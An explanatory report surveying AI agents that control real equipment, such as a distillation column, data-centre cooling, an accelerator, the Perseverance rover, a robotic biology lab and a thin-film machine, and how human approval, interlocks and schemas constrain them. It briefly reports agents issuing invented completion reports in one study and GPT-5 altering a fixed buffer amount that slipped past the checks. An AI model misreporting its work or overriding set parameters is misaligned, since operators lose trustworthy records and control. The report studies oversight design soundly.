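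From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the agent ran the column for 35 days (840 hours). No one had to take over manually, and all the product met its specification. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators called several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in 2023, after about another year of operation in which the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa reported a 40% saving in steam compared with manual control. According to a footnote in the announcement, this covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the plant's total steam use. By 2026 the system had run for more than four years, which makes it the best evidence here that a trained agent can keep controlling a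 real process.

Yokogawa's accounts conflict on whether the same model stayed in use after a maintenance shutdown in which the plant was modified. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said that it could, and cited this as a sign of robustness. The later article with the plant's staff reports that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. If the later article is right, the year of operation shows that Yokogawa could keep a working agent on the column, but not that the same policy worked before and after the plant was modified.

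### Cooling data centres and buildings

Google had earlier given AI control of the cooling equipment in its data centres. Its first system, from 2016, only made recommendations, and managers decided whether to follow them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40% of cooling energy. Following the recommendations took operators a lot of effort, so Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, built a version that controlled the cooling directly.

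*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cycle that repeats every five minutes. The system takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system discards actions whose predicted outcome is uncertain and picks the most efficient of the remaining actions that meet the safety constraints. The data centre's local control system checks the commands against its own constraints before carrying them out.

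That double check is one of eight safeguards. Others monitor the system continuously, return it to a neutral state if it breaks a constraint, and smooth the handover so the equipment doesn't jolt. Conventional rules serve as a backup, and operators can override the AI at any time. DeepMind also kept the system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings as a result.

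Over nine months, the improvement over historical performance before AI control grew from 12% to around 30%. DeepMind measured electricity per unit of cooling, which corrects for changes in demand, while the Fadhili percentages may not. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) questions whether this case counts as reinforcement learning, because it finds no public primary source establishing that the system was more than a predictor combined with a search for the best action.

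The survey does count a later project, which DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports live experiments with energy savings of about 9% at a university campus and 13% at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. These were A/B tests that compared the agent with Trane's existing rules on the same equipment. The agent met the comfort requirements about as often as the rules did.

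These savings are the most trustworthy of the group because the comparison was the fairest, and they are well below the 30 and 40% from before-and-after comparisons. The equipment differed, so the method of measurement can't explain the whole gap, but the gap is still a good reason to wait for a controlled comparison before relying on the Fadhili figures.

### A new process means new training

All of these agents had a narrow job with a measurable goal, and engineers had chosen the sensors, actions and reward in advance. Within that job, the Yokkaichi agent handled weather and daily changes in its raw material for years. Yokogawa says its technology can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", but these deployments don't show how far. Handling a seasonal swing that the engineers expected is much easier than handling a fault that nobody put in the simulator.

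Applying FKDPP to a different process takes a new project. When Yokogawa and a Kyoto brewery used it to plan fermentation temperatures, they first needed a simulation of the brewery's process. The brewmaster reviewed the plan and set the temperatures by hand, and fermentation took 240 hours instead of 336. Staff at Yokkaichi want to extend the approach to the polymerisation plant next door, but they expect this to be difficult even though they already have a working agent on the column.

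The Yokkaichi agent also could not take on tasks beyond its two valves, such as finding out why a pump is vibrating or writing a shutdown procedure. Language models are better suited to such work, but Yokogawa solutions architect Karthik Gopalakrishnan told Control Global that generative AI was ready to make recommendations in plants, but not yet to control them in a closed loop. Joo and Kim's live runs on an air-handling plant are an early exception.

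## A particle accelerator and a Mars rover: agents that write commands for people to approve

Language-model agents have also written commands for a particle accelerator in Berkeley, California, and for NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. Both agents were on the third rung of the ladder of authority, where the agent writes a plan and a person approves it. They wrote the full sequence of commands in advance, and the machine then ran it without further input from the model, so the model's slowness was not a problem.

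### One request at the Advanced Light Source

The Advanced Light Source (ALS) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is a synchrotron, an accelerator in which electrons circle a ring and give off intense X-rays. The X-rays feed more than 40 beamlines, stations where scientists use them to study materials, chemicals and biological samples. The control system, EPICS, exposes over 230,000 variables. Any interruption of the beam delays dozens of experiments at once by at least 30 minutes, and possibly several hours.

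In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2026) connected a language-model agent called the Accelerator Assistant to this machine. They demonstrated it on the ring's insertion devices, magnets that make the electrons emit X-rays. Operators tune each device by changing the gap between its magnets, which also affects the electron beam. The experiment tested for hysteresis, in which the beam's size at a given gap depends on whether the gap opened or closed to reach that width.

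The user typed the request in ordinary English. It asked for the smallest and largest gap of every device over the last three days, and then for a script to move each device from its largest gap to its smallest and back while measuring the beam's vertical size. The script was to sample 30 points, wait five seconds at each for the magnets to settle, and take five measurements. The agent handled the request in six steps:

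1. It condensed the request into a short task description and decided, tool by tool, which of its tools were relevant.
2. It wrote a complete plan before calling any tool, listing what each step needed and what it would produce. An operator can read or change the plan at this point.
3. A small, fast model turned "the last three days" into exact dates, and a search agent found the EPICS names for the gaps and the beam size.
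4. The software fetched the gap readings from the archive, and a generated script picked out the smallest and largest.
5. The model wrote the scan script in three calls: first what the script should achieve, then the format of the results, then the Python code. The software analysed the code automatically, and after an operator's approval the script moved the magnets and recorded the beam.
6. Another generated script plotted beam size against gap.

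The plots showed no significant hysteresis, as the physicists expected. An experiment with a predictable result is a sensible first demonstration because a mistake in the script would probably show up in the plot. However, it doesn't test how the agent handles a surprising result.

Hellert and colleagues write that the system executes experiments "autonomously", but an operator at the ALS has to approve all write access to the control system. Each approval appears to cover a whole script and so allows a long series of magnet movements. The operator therefore has to catch any error by reading the code before it runs. They don't report how often operators rejected or corrected a script.

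The agent also worked under the same safety constraints as a human operator. Its framework, Osprey, lets a facility set a permitted range for each variable and list the variables that the agent may or may not change. These limits can't exclude every harmful command. Hellert and colleagues warn that a small mistake, such as a wrong magnet setting, can lose the beam or damage hardware.

### Finding the right channel

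The search for EPICS names in step 3 is the part with the best evidence. The ALS has accumulated names for over 40 years, with different conventions for different equipment and many missing or outdated descriptions. An early version of the search let the agent query the database of names directly. The agent sent many overlapping queries, and each question cost about $1 and took 10 to 20 seconds. The answers were often reasonable, but the team judged this version unsuitable for production (Hellert, Agladze and colleagues, 2025, *From Natural Language to Control Signals*).

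The working version searches a software layer that accelerator physicists already had, which arranges about 10,000 key variables in a tree by system, type of device and kind of signal. The agent moves through this tree with seven tools, such as one that lists the device types within a system, and has no tool for sending commands. It cannot access the other 220,000 or so variables, including any that an unusual fault might make relevant.

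With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model from Anthropic, this search averaged 93% accuracy on 104 questions that the team developed with 15 accelerator physicists. Every name it returns must exist in the tree, so the remaining errors are omissions or real channels that the user did not want. A wrong but real channel is the more dangerous error, because EPICS would reject a command to a nonexistent magnet but might well carry out a command to the wrong one. If each lookup succeeded independently 93% of the time, both lookups in a two-lookup task would be right only about 86% of the time. An operator who approves a script therefore needs to check the channel names as well as the logic.

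Similar searches got 90% or more right on smaller sets of questions at other facilities. At a small laser facility in Santa Barbara with about 300 channels, the team gave the cryptic entries readable names and put the whole list in the prompt. For accelerators that use the naming system of the European XFEL, a 3-km X-ray laser in Germany, an agent found 58 of 60 addresses by working through each address one part at a time. As in Joo and Kim's tests on plant records, results depended heavily on how well people had described the equipment.

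### Was preparation a hundred times faster?

Hellert and colleagues report as their main result that the agent cut preparation time by a factor of about 100, even compared with an expert. They compare "several hours" of writing and debugging a script by hand with "a few minutes" using the agent. Those durations are consistent with a factor of 100 (five hours against three minutes), but also with a factor of 36 (three hours against five minutes).

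The measurement took about an hour either way. With the more favourable figures, the whole job goes from six hours to a little over one, roughly six times faster. With the less favourable figures, it is a little under four times faster. Even the smaller speedup would be very useful to a physicist, particularly for experiments too rare for anyone to have written a program in advance.

The baseline of several hours is also a rough estimate of what such a task would "typically" take. Hellert and colleagues did not time an expert doing this one, and they don't say whether the few minutes include the operator's review of the code. Most importantly, they present a single representative task and no success rate over many. If the agent needed three attempts at the next task, or produced a script with a subtle error, the average saving would be smaller.

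Errors could matter more than speed at a machine like this. If 40 beamlines are in use, a half-hour interruption wastes 20 hours of beamline time. An agent that saved a few hours of scripting on each task but caused an extra interruption every few tasks would waste more time than it saved. The demonstration went well, but we can't tell from one success how often an agent would cause interruptions.

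### Agents in use at beamlines

Earlier language-model agents for accelerators did less. Hellert and colleagues mention GAIA, a prototype assistant at a research accelerator that could consult logbooks and trigger control routines. They also mention a study in which a model adjusted a beamline's optics from written instructions.

More is happening at the beamlines themselves, where a mistake usually threatens one experiment rather than all of them. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at the Advanced Photon Source (APS), a synchrotron at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. It also mentions VISION, an assistant that scientists used to run a voice-controlled experiment at another synchrotron, the National Synchrotron Light Source II.

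By September 2026, APS staff had deployed agents to control instruments at two beamlines, search logbooks and technical documents, and analyse several kinds of X-ray data. A program at a third beamline, the Bionanoprobe, uses several specialised model calls to look for regions of a sample that deserve a closer scan. Other systems were still under development, including AutoPILOT, which drafts measurement commands in a chat panel and has the user review each one before it runs. Du and colleagues describe the field as moving "toward production use".

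Their report gives advice from people who build and run these systems rather than trial results, so it mostly shows what they have learned to guard against. Its basic rule is to treat the agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". A limit on how far a motor may travel, for example, belongs in the equipment's firmware or control software, where it holds whatever the model does. A prompt can't enforce the limit because the model can misread it. For facilities that use EPICS, Du and colleagues suggest a separate gateway whose restrictions agents can't remove by writing new code. It lets agents read a selected set of variables and write only to the channels that a particular job needs.

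They also recommend giving agents large, tested actions instead of many small ones. To take an image, an agent should call one tool with the location and scan settings, and ordinary code should move the motors, open the shutter and read the detector in the right order. This gives the model fewer chances to get the order wrong. But it also limits what the agent can do, so the APS keeps direct access to individual devices for diagnosis and set-up.

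Du and colleagues also warn that a command may have gone through even if no reply came back, so the software should check before sending it again. That would help against failures like the doubled command in Hofmann and colleagues' tests. To guard against invented reports like those in Joo and Kim's tests, it would help to follow another rule Du and colleagues insist on, that an agent's claim to have finished a job must never replace the control system's own record.

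The APS's tool server, BAIT MCP, illustrates both the protection and its limits. Many APS beamlines describe their instruments in the same format, so one server can work with all of them. An agent can get a reading from the control system at any time. A command to move something, however, has to use the single slot in which the control system also runs measurements, so the system refuses the command if a scan is under way.

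This protection covers only commands that pass through that control system. It can't detect a person or a second program moving a motor by another route. BAIT MCP has no approval step of its own, and some of its tools move hardware as soon as an agent calls them. Its developers expect the program around the model to ask for confirmation, and Du and colleagues say that a program without this feature will move hardware without review. Whether a person approves each movement can therefore depend on a setting in that program.

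### Planning a drive with a 20-minute delay

Perseverance is a car-sized rover that has explored Jezero Crater on Mars since February 2021. Nobody can steer it live because radio signals take too long to reach it. The delay varies with the positions of the planets, from 4 to 24 minutes each way according to Jalopnik's *Mars Rover Can't Escape AI Even On A Whole Separate Planet*. In December 2025 it was about 20 minutes, so if a driver had spotted a dangerous rock in a camera image and sent a command to stop, the command would have arrived at least 40 minutes after the rover took the image.

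People at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover for NASA, therefore plan each drive in advance. They study terrain images and data, then mark out a route with waypoints, which are fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. The waypoints are usually no more than 100 metres apart, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The team sends the plan and sees the result only later. A poor route can end a mission. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

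JPL had Anthropic's model Claude choose the waypoints for two rover drives in December 2025. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the more detailed account of the process, though the company has an interest in presenting its model favorably. The engineers worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting the model read files and write programs. A single prompt was not enough, so they first gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving the rover.

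Claude then examined images of the area from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera orbiting Mars, and data on the steepness of the ground. It identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, and joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path around the hazards. It reviewed its route and revised the waypoints. Finally, it wrote the drive as commands in Rover Markup Language, a format engineers developed for an earlier pair of Mars rovers.

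### What the engineers checked and changed

JPL ran the commands through its digital twin of the rover, a simulation that the team uses every day, to check that they would work with the rover's flight software, project the rover's position along the route and look for hazards. According to JPL, the check covered more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the kind of readings that the rover reports about itself. The number of variables is little indication of how well the simulation represented the ground.

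The engineers also reviewed the route themselves and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. In the one it describes, the human drivers divided the route more finely where it ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. They used images from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen and which showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did.

This detail contradicts JPL's announcement, which said that the AI created the route without input from human route planners and that it used the same imagery and data as they do. Anthropic had little reason to invent a human correction to its own model's work, so its version is probably more accurate. Claude may have handled the corridor less precisely only because it lacked the pictures, which a future test could easily include.

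Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Both drives were substantial but well within the rover's normal abilities. In June 2025 it covered 411.7 metres in one Martian day, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). The second AI-planned drive averaged about 98 metres an hour over two and a half hours, compared with about 94 for the record drive. These figures give no evidence that the AI's route slowed the rover down or sped it up.

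### The rover did its own steering

Between waypoints, an onboard program called AutoNav steers the rover. It takes images as the rover moves, builds a three-dimensional map of hazards and picks a path around them. Perseverance has used AutoNav for about 90% of its driving distance (Gough, 2026, *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*). AutoNav predates the experiment with Claude and does not use Claude.

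AutoNav avoids nearby hazards, while the waypoints set the longer route. The rover's navigation can detect hazards up to about 15 metres ahead, according to Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*. That range is enough to avoid a boulder, but too short to show that a promising gap leads into a field of sand 80 metres further on. The orbital images show the sand field but may miss a small rock. Claude did the long-range planning, which human planners normally do.

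JPL's animation of the second drive, *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, shows how the work was split between the AI that planned the route and the rover's own software. The black lines fanning out in front of the rover are paths that its software was comparing at that moment, and a circle ahead marks one of the planned waypoints. Jalopnik reports that the rover deviated slightly from the planned route in response to what it found on the way.

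| Part of the drive | Who or what decided it |
|---|---|
| Which data and driving experience the model received | JPL engineers |
| The overall route, the first set of waypoints and the commands | Claude |
| The finer division of the route between the sand ripples | Human rover drivers |
| Whether the plan was fit to send | JPL engineers, with the help of the simulation |
| The exact path around obstacles between waypoints | AutoNav, on the rover |

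Claude finished its work before the commands left Earth and took no part in executing the route, though some press reports gave it credit for everything. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* described the route as "planned and executed entirely" by a vision-language model, one that takes images as well as text.

The quality of Claude's route is hard to judge from the drives alone, because AutoNav might have steered around rocks that the plan overlooked, and reviewers had already corrected at least one stretch. Two successes are also too few to estimate a failure rate. In a more informative test, Claude and human planners would independently plan the same twenty or thirty drives, and reviewers who didn't know the origin of each plan would count the waypoints they had to move. Neither JPL's nor Anthropic's announcement gives such a count for the two December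 drives.

### Half the planning time, by estimate

The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time it takes to plan a route. This is a forecast published by Anthropic, and neither announcement gives the number of hours a route takes with or without the model. A fair comparison would include the time spent reviewing Claude's plan. It would also divide the time spent assembling the background material among all later drives, so the saving would depend on how often the team used the system.

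Halving planning time is still more plausible than the hundredfold gain at the ALS, because it leaves time for people to check the images and run the simulation. The total time can't be shorter than those steps take. If Claude produced waypoints instantly but review took half as long as planning does now, the saving could not exceed 50%.

It is unclear whether the rover's planners have adopted the method. By late October 2026, neither NASA nor the press appeared to have reported another AI-planned drive. In *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars*, published in August, Brown (2026) mentioned only the 2025 test. The same month, in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars*, Loupia (2026) wrote that NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing routes, which could mean a continuing trial or just the December demonstration. On 11 October, Perseverance set a record for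 the distance driven on another world, with a total of 45.22 km. The two drives Claude planned account for 1% of that distance.

Another AI system, the On Board Planner, has a longer record on Perseverance. This scheduling software, which is separate from both Claude and AutoNav, has been on the rover since late 2023. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes how it saves time and energy by making scheduling decisions on the spot. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the planner has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%. The planner can change the schedule on Mars without waiting for Earth, whereas people approved every route from Claude before the rover moved.

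## A biology laboratory run remotely by GPT-5

At a biology laboratory in Boston, software did the checking that people did for the accelerator and the Mars rover. OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed hundreds of plates of experiments, a program checked that each design was valid, and robots ran the experiments. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the project in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published in February 2026.

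The aim was to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. Biologists usually produce a protein by putting DNA into living cells and waiting for the cells to grow and make it. In the cell-free method, they break the cells open and keep the molecular machinery that makes proteins. They mix this extract, called the lysate, with DNA that encodes the protein, and add amino acids, salts and a source of energy. The method is fast, but the ingredients affect each other in ways that are hard to predict, and the lysate and DNA are expensive.

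Ginkgo provided a cloud laboratory, an automated lab that people operate remotely through software. Each cart in the lab holds a robotic arm and one instrument, such as a liquid dispenser or an incubator. A track moves samples between carts, and Ginkgo's Catalyst software coordinates the work.

In six rounds over about six months, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The ingredients of the best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 for the best earlier recipe. The reagents, meaning everything except lysate and DNA, cost 57% less, and the protein yield per litre was 27% higher.

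### One round, from a text file to a glowing plate

GPT-5 never sent a command to a robot. Its output was a JSON file, a structured text format that programs can read, and each file described one plastic plate with 384 small wells. An entry for one mixture might look like this, with invented names and amounts:

```
{"sample": "mix_17", "replicates": 4,
 "reagents_nL": {"ribose": 1500, "buffer": 1200, "spermidine": 100}}
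```

A plate held 78 mixtures in four wells each, so that the team could see how much the results varied by chance. The other wells held controls and known amounts of finished protein. A round then went as follows:

1. A schema written with Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, tested the file. The plate needed the right layout, controls and number of replicates, and every ingredient had to be in stock and in a permitted volume.
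2. The team selected from the valid designs. In some rounds a second language model, told to act as a senior scientist, scored them, and in others the choice was random.
3. Code converted the file into a run of a Catalyst protocol. Ginkgo's staff had written all the protocols.
4. The robots filled each well with 20 microlitres: 2 of a standard buffer, 11 for the ingredients GPT-5 could vary, 2 of DNA and 5 of lysate. The plate then usually spent 20 hours at 30 °C.
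5. The test protein, superfolder green fluorescent protein (sfGFP), glows green. An instrument measured the brightness of each well, and software converted it to grams per litre by comparison with the known samples.
6. The yields went back to GPT-5 in another JSON file. The model analysed them, wrote a laboratory notebook entry and designed new plates.

Incubation took much longer than the model's part of each cycle, which took about an hour according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

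This is close to the fourth rung of the ladder of authority, writing within limits, but the limits were unusually tight. GPT-5 could decide what went into the wells, but not how an arm moved or how hot the incubator ran. Smith and colleagues chose this division so that the model would explore the biology instead of debugging robot protocols.

### What changed between rounds

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
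|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had only its general knowledge, with no example recipes or data |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from the first round |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | A computer, internet access, analysis software, the paper with the record to beat and more detailed data; also better DNA and lysate |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same set-up as in round 4 |
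| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Selection of designs with a scoring guide written by human experts |

The table lists a total of 480 plates and about 28,000 mixtures. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 mixtures for the six rounds, and 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates for the whole project. They don't explain the differences.

Ginkgo's staff had to fix the experiment early on. In the first round, yields in supposedly identical wells could vary by more than 40%, which GPT-5 criticised in its notebook entries. The staff diluted some stock solutions so that the dispenser could handle them accurately and changed others that were forming solids. The typical variation fell to 17%, which gave GPT-5 much less noisy data to learn from.

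The biggest improvement came in round 4, when several things changed at once. GPT-5 received its new tools and the preprint from Michael Jewett's laboratory that described the record recipe. Ginkgo's staff had also just switched to a different DNA design and improved their lysate. Smith and colleagues credit the jump to all these changes together. To separate their effects, someone would have to remake the best round-3 mixtures with the new DNA and lysate, and run round 4 with and without the preprint.

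Some evidence suggests that GPT-5 did more than search through combinations. Before it had the preprint, it identified a group of costly ingredients, the nucleoside triphosphates, and suggested replacing them with cheaper monophosphates, a swap that was central to Jewett's own savings. But *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Jewett called the final recipe "broadly similar" to his and said it was hard to know how much his published work had helped. The ingredient lists support him, since the cheapest new recipe uses his ingredients in different amounts, apart from one substitution that his laboratory had also reported.

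### Where the 40% came from

The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. Jewett's recipe cost $1,676 per litre and yielded about 2.4 grams, or $698 per gram. The new recipe yielded 3.04 grams at $422 per gram, so a litre cost about $1,280. The new mixture was 23% cheaper per litre and produced 27% more protein, and the two changes contributed about equally to the lower cost per gram.

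Most of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA, which made up over 90% of the cost of Jewett's recipe. Lysate fell from 30% to 25% of the volume, and DNA concentration fell by about 40%. These lower amounts were the standard settings in Ginkgo's protocol and are the same in the six best recipes, so GPT-5 doesn't appear to have chosen them. By a rough calculation from the published costs, the other reagents account for only about a sixth of the saving per litre. GPT-5 still deserves some credit for the rest, because its recipes had to work with less lysate and DNA.

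It is also hard to tell how much of the higher yield came from the new mixture. The baseline is the figure Jewett's laboratory published for its own recipe, which was not measured with Ginkgo's improved lysate. If the old recipe would also have yielded more with that lysate, the 27% overstates the new mixture's effect.

The headline figures come from tests of promising recipes that the team ran by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, as Jewett's laboratory had, rather than in the robots' plates. Reactions in tubes get more oxygen and usually produce more protein. In a 384-well plate, the cheapest recipe yielded 0.29 grams per litre, barely more than the roughly 0.25 estimated for Jewett's. Another of GPT-5's recipes averaged 0.72 in plates, although its results varied widely. In tubes, it was still 38% cheaper than Jewett's. That recipe is probably more useful to a laboratory that works with robots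 and plates.

### What people did, and what the checks missed

People chose the problem and the goal, wrote the protocols and the schema, made the lysate, purified the protein standards and bought the new ingredients. Eight people handled materials and did the manual experiments, and six monitored the laboratory remotely. Smith and colleagues write that human intervention was largely limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials, which fairly describes running a plate but not the whole project.

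The schema rejected enough designs that the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as were needed. The team found fundamental design flaws in only two of the 480 plates that ran (under 1%). This figure is a poor measure of how often GPT-5 made mistakes because it excludes every design that the schema rejected.

Both flawed plates had passed the checks. On one, GPT-5 tried to reduce the fixed amount of buffer to make room for more ingredients, and the wells ended up with too much liquid. This seems to be the incident OpenAI's Joy Jiao described to Scientific American, in which the model set the amount of water to a negative number. The laboratory ran the plate anyway, and the team tightened the schema afterwards. On the other plate, GPT-5's code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting units. The wells got glucose and ribose but none of the other ingredients GPT-5 was supposed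 to choose, and they made no protein.

The second error shows the limit of this kind of check, since the schema could verify that the robots were able to make a mixture but not that it was worth making. A biologist would probably have noticed a plate of sugar water immediately.

### One protein, and half of twelve others

GPT-5 optimised the production of one protein, sfGFP, in one cell-free system. When the team tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins, six reached a yield high enough to see with a standard laboratory stain, and a more sensitive test detected nine. The recipe therefore has some use for other proteins, but the 40% saving applies only to sfGFP.

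In the interview *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs, AI-designed experiments* (Buntz, 2026), Shetty said that a different protein would need more rounds of optimisation, repeating a biologists' saying, "you get what you screen for". Those rounds could reuse the same software and robots, so the procedure, rather than the recipe, may carry over to other proteins.

The companies also have a commercial interest in the result. All the paper's authors are current or former employees of OpenAI or Ginkgo, which funded the work, and Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) announced on the day of publication that it was selling the improved mixture. As of June, the paper had not been peer reviewed, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026).

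### The missing comparison with an ordinary algorithm

Researchers were using machine learning to improve cell-free mixtures years before GPT-5. A common method is Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts the yield of untested mixtures and the algorithm picks the ones most worth trying. Smith and colleagues cite earlier machine-learning work but did not run a conventional algorithm alongside GPT-5.

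That makes it hard to tell how much the language model added. Jewett's team tested 1,231 mixtures, and GPT-5 tested more than 20 times as many. With so many trials, a conventional algorithm might have found an equally cheap recipe. But GPT-5 started without any data, read papers and proposed ingredients that weren't on the list, which such an algorithm normally can't do. A fair test would give both the same lysate, ingredients and number of plates, and it would cost little compared with the original project.

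Jewett raised a similar objection about human scientists, which led to plans for a contest. The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest* reports that Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, spent months preparing to match a top scientist against OpenAI's latest models. 张's September 2026 article, *AI杀入科学家“主场”！OpenAI智能体将挑战人类蛋白质设计*, says that Jewett was to compete alone against OpenAI's agents, with both sides using Ginkgo's robots. Ginkgo called off the match shortly before its first round on 14 September and opened the contest to any scientist.

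The new plan was to start in mid-October and finish by the end of the year. Teams would submit recipes for three proteins, beginning with sfGFP, and could each add up to ten ingredients to Ginkgo's list. The later proteins would also be judged on qualities such as correct folding. This would be a better test of the agents than the first experiment because people would have the same robots. It would also show how newer models perform, since the February results all come from GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

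No independent laboratory appears to have published a replication. Attempting one should have become easier in March 2026, when Ginkgo opened its cloud laboratory to outside researchers, with prices starting at $39 per run.

### Why the task suited an agent

GPT-5 had three advantages that few machines offer. It could try thousands of mixtures in parallel, each in a drop of liquid, so no single choice mattered much. A bad mixture damaged nothing. The miscalculated plate wasted some reagents and a day in the incubator, whereas one wrong magnet setting at the Advanced Light Source could interrupt 40 beamlines. Finally, every well produced a number that was hard to misread. Under these conditions, an agent with a 10% success rate can do very well because it only has to keep the successes.

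The second advantage doesn't hold for biology in general, since other experiments can involve dangerous organisms or toxins. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that a model's ability to improve laboratory protocols may affect biosecurity.

Other automated laboratories have more trouble scoring their results. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix and bake powders to make new materials, and an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments. The laboratory reported dozens of new materials in 2023, then had to correct the paper after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* Deciding whether a material is new takes interpretation, unlike measuring a protein's glow with a plate reader, and a fast laboratory can repeat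 a misinterpretation many times before anyone notices.

The A-Lab's robots also depend on people when something physical goes wrong. If a rack jams or a sample spills, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert, sometimes in the middle of the night. The student can check the cameras and try to fix the problem remotely.

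## An agent that wrote recipes for a thin-film machine

A thin-film machine makes one sample at a time, over an hour or more, so an agent gets only a handful of attempts, whereas GPT-5 could fill thousands of wells in the Boston laboratory and keep the few good mixtures. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 test under this constraint. The team, based mainly at Zhejiang University in China, had Claude models write the recipes for a real machine that coats glass with layers a few nanometres thick. The first two mirrors missed the target by about 20%. After the agent made two corrections, the error was 0.79%.

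The machine works by magnetron sputtering. In a vacuum chamber, an electric discharge turns a low-pressure gas, usually argon, into a plasma. Charged atoms from the plasma hit a slab of the coating material, known as the source, and knock atoms out of it. Some of these atoms land on the glass and form a film. Magnets behind the source hold the plasma close to it, which makes the film grow faster.

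No single material reflects X-rays well when they arrive head-on. A stack of alternating heavy and light layers can do better, because each boundary reflects a little and the reflections add up if the spacing is right. Bragg's condition gives the right spacing:

m·λ = 2d·sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength, θ the angle between the beam and the surface, m a whole number called the order, and d the period, the thickness of one pair of layers. At a given angle, a mirror with a period 20% too long reflects a wavelength 20% too long.

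The agent had to make 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers. Each pair had to be 6.85 nm thick, with 1.47 nm of ruthenium (21.5%) and 5.38 nm of carbon. A 19.7 nm layer of ruthenium underneath helps the stack stick to the glass.

Before the first deposition, Penkov and colleagues decided that a recipe would pass if the mirror's average period was within 3% of its target. Three earlier mirrors that people had made with identical timings differed by 1.7%, so meeting a much stricter limit would have depended partly on luck. But 3% of 6.85 nm is 0.21 nm, and the team says such mirrors need control to about 0.1 nm. A recipe could therefore pass without producing a mirror precise enough to use.

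### What the agent could command

A holder carries the glass from one source to the next, and a shutter sets how long each source coats it. The Windows computer that runs the recipe can't keep time accurately enough, so it hands short sequences, such as opening the shutter for a given time, to dedicated motor controllers. A PLC looks after the vacuum and gas. The agent worked above all of this, writing a recipe as text in the machine's own language. Reduced to its core, the first one came to this:

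```
repeat 30 times:
    carbon      133.43 s
    ruthenium    31.26 s
```

The full recipe also had to open the right valves, start both discharges and leave the machine in a safe state.

An MCP server gave the agent access to the control software through 17 tools. Twelve read the machine's state, its alarms or the rules of the recipe language. Four check, upload, start or abort a recipe. The last commands a device directly, but the agent's access key did not allow it to use that tool. The control software checked every call against the key and applied the same interlocks as it does to a human operator. Within those limits the agent could start a recipe without anyone approving each command, which puts it on the fourth rung of the ladder of authority.

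The agent could not evaluate its own work. People measured the finished mirrors with X-rays and entered the results in a notebook where the agent could read and write only its own project. The agent also had no access to the laboratory's past records. A separate model session, which the team calls the supervising session, read them and passed on the deposition rates.

### Correct arithmetic with outdated rates

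The records gave a rate of 0.04711 nm per second for ruthenium, from four past runs, and 0.04030 for carbon, from six. The agent divided the thickness it wanted by these rates to get its layer times. Multiplying back gives

31.26 s × 0.04711 nm/s + 133.43 s × 0.04030 nm/s = 1.473 nm + 5.377 nm = 6.85 nm.

That calculation was sound. A few months earlier, people had used almost the same times, 31 and 133 seconds, and got a period of 6.854 nm. But the agent's recipe produced 8.254 nm, and a second mirror made with it had a period of 8.191 nm. Carbon was now depositing about 30% faster than the recorded rate, so its layers were about 7.0 nm thick. The ruthenium layers were too thin, at 1.19 nm.

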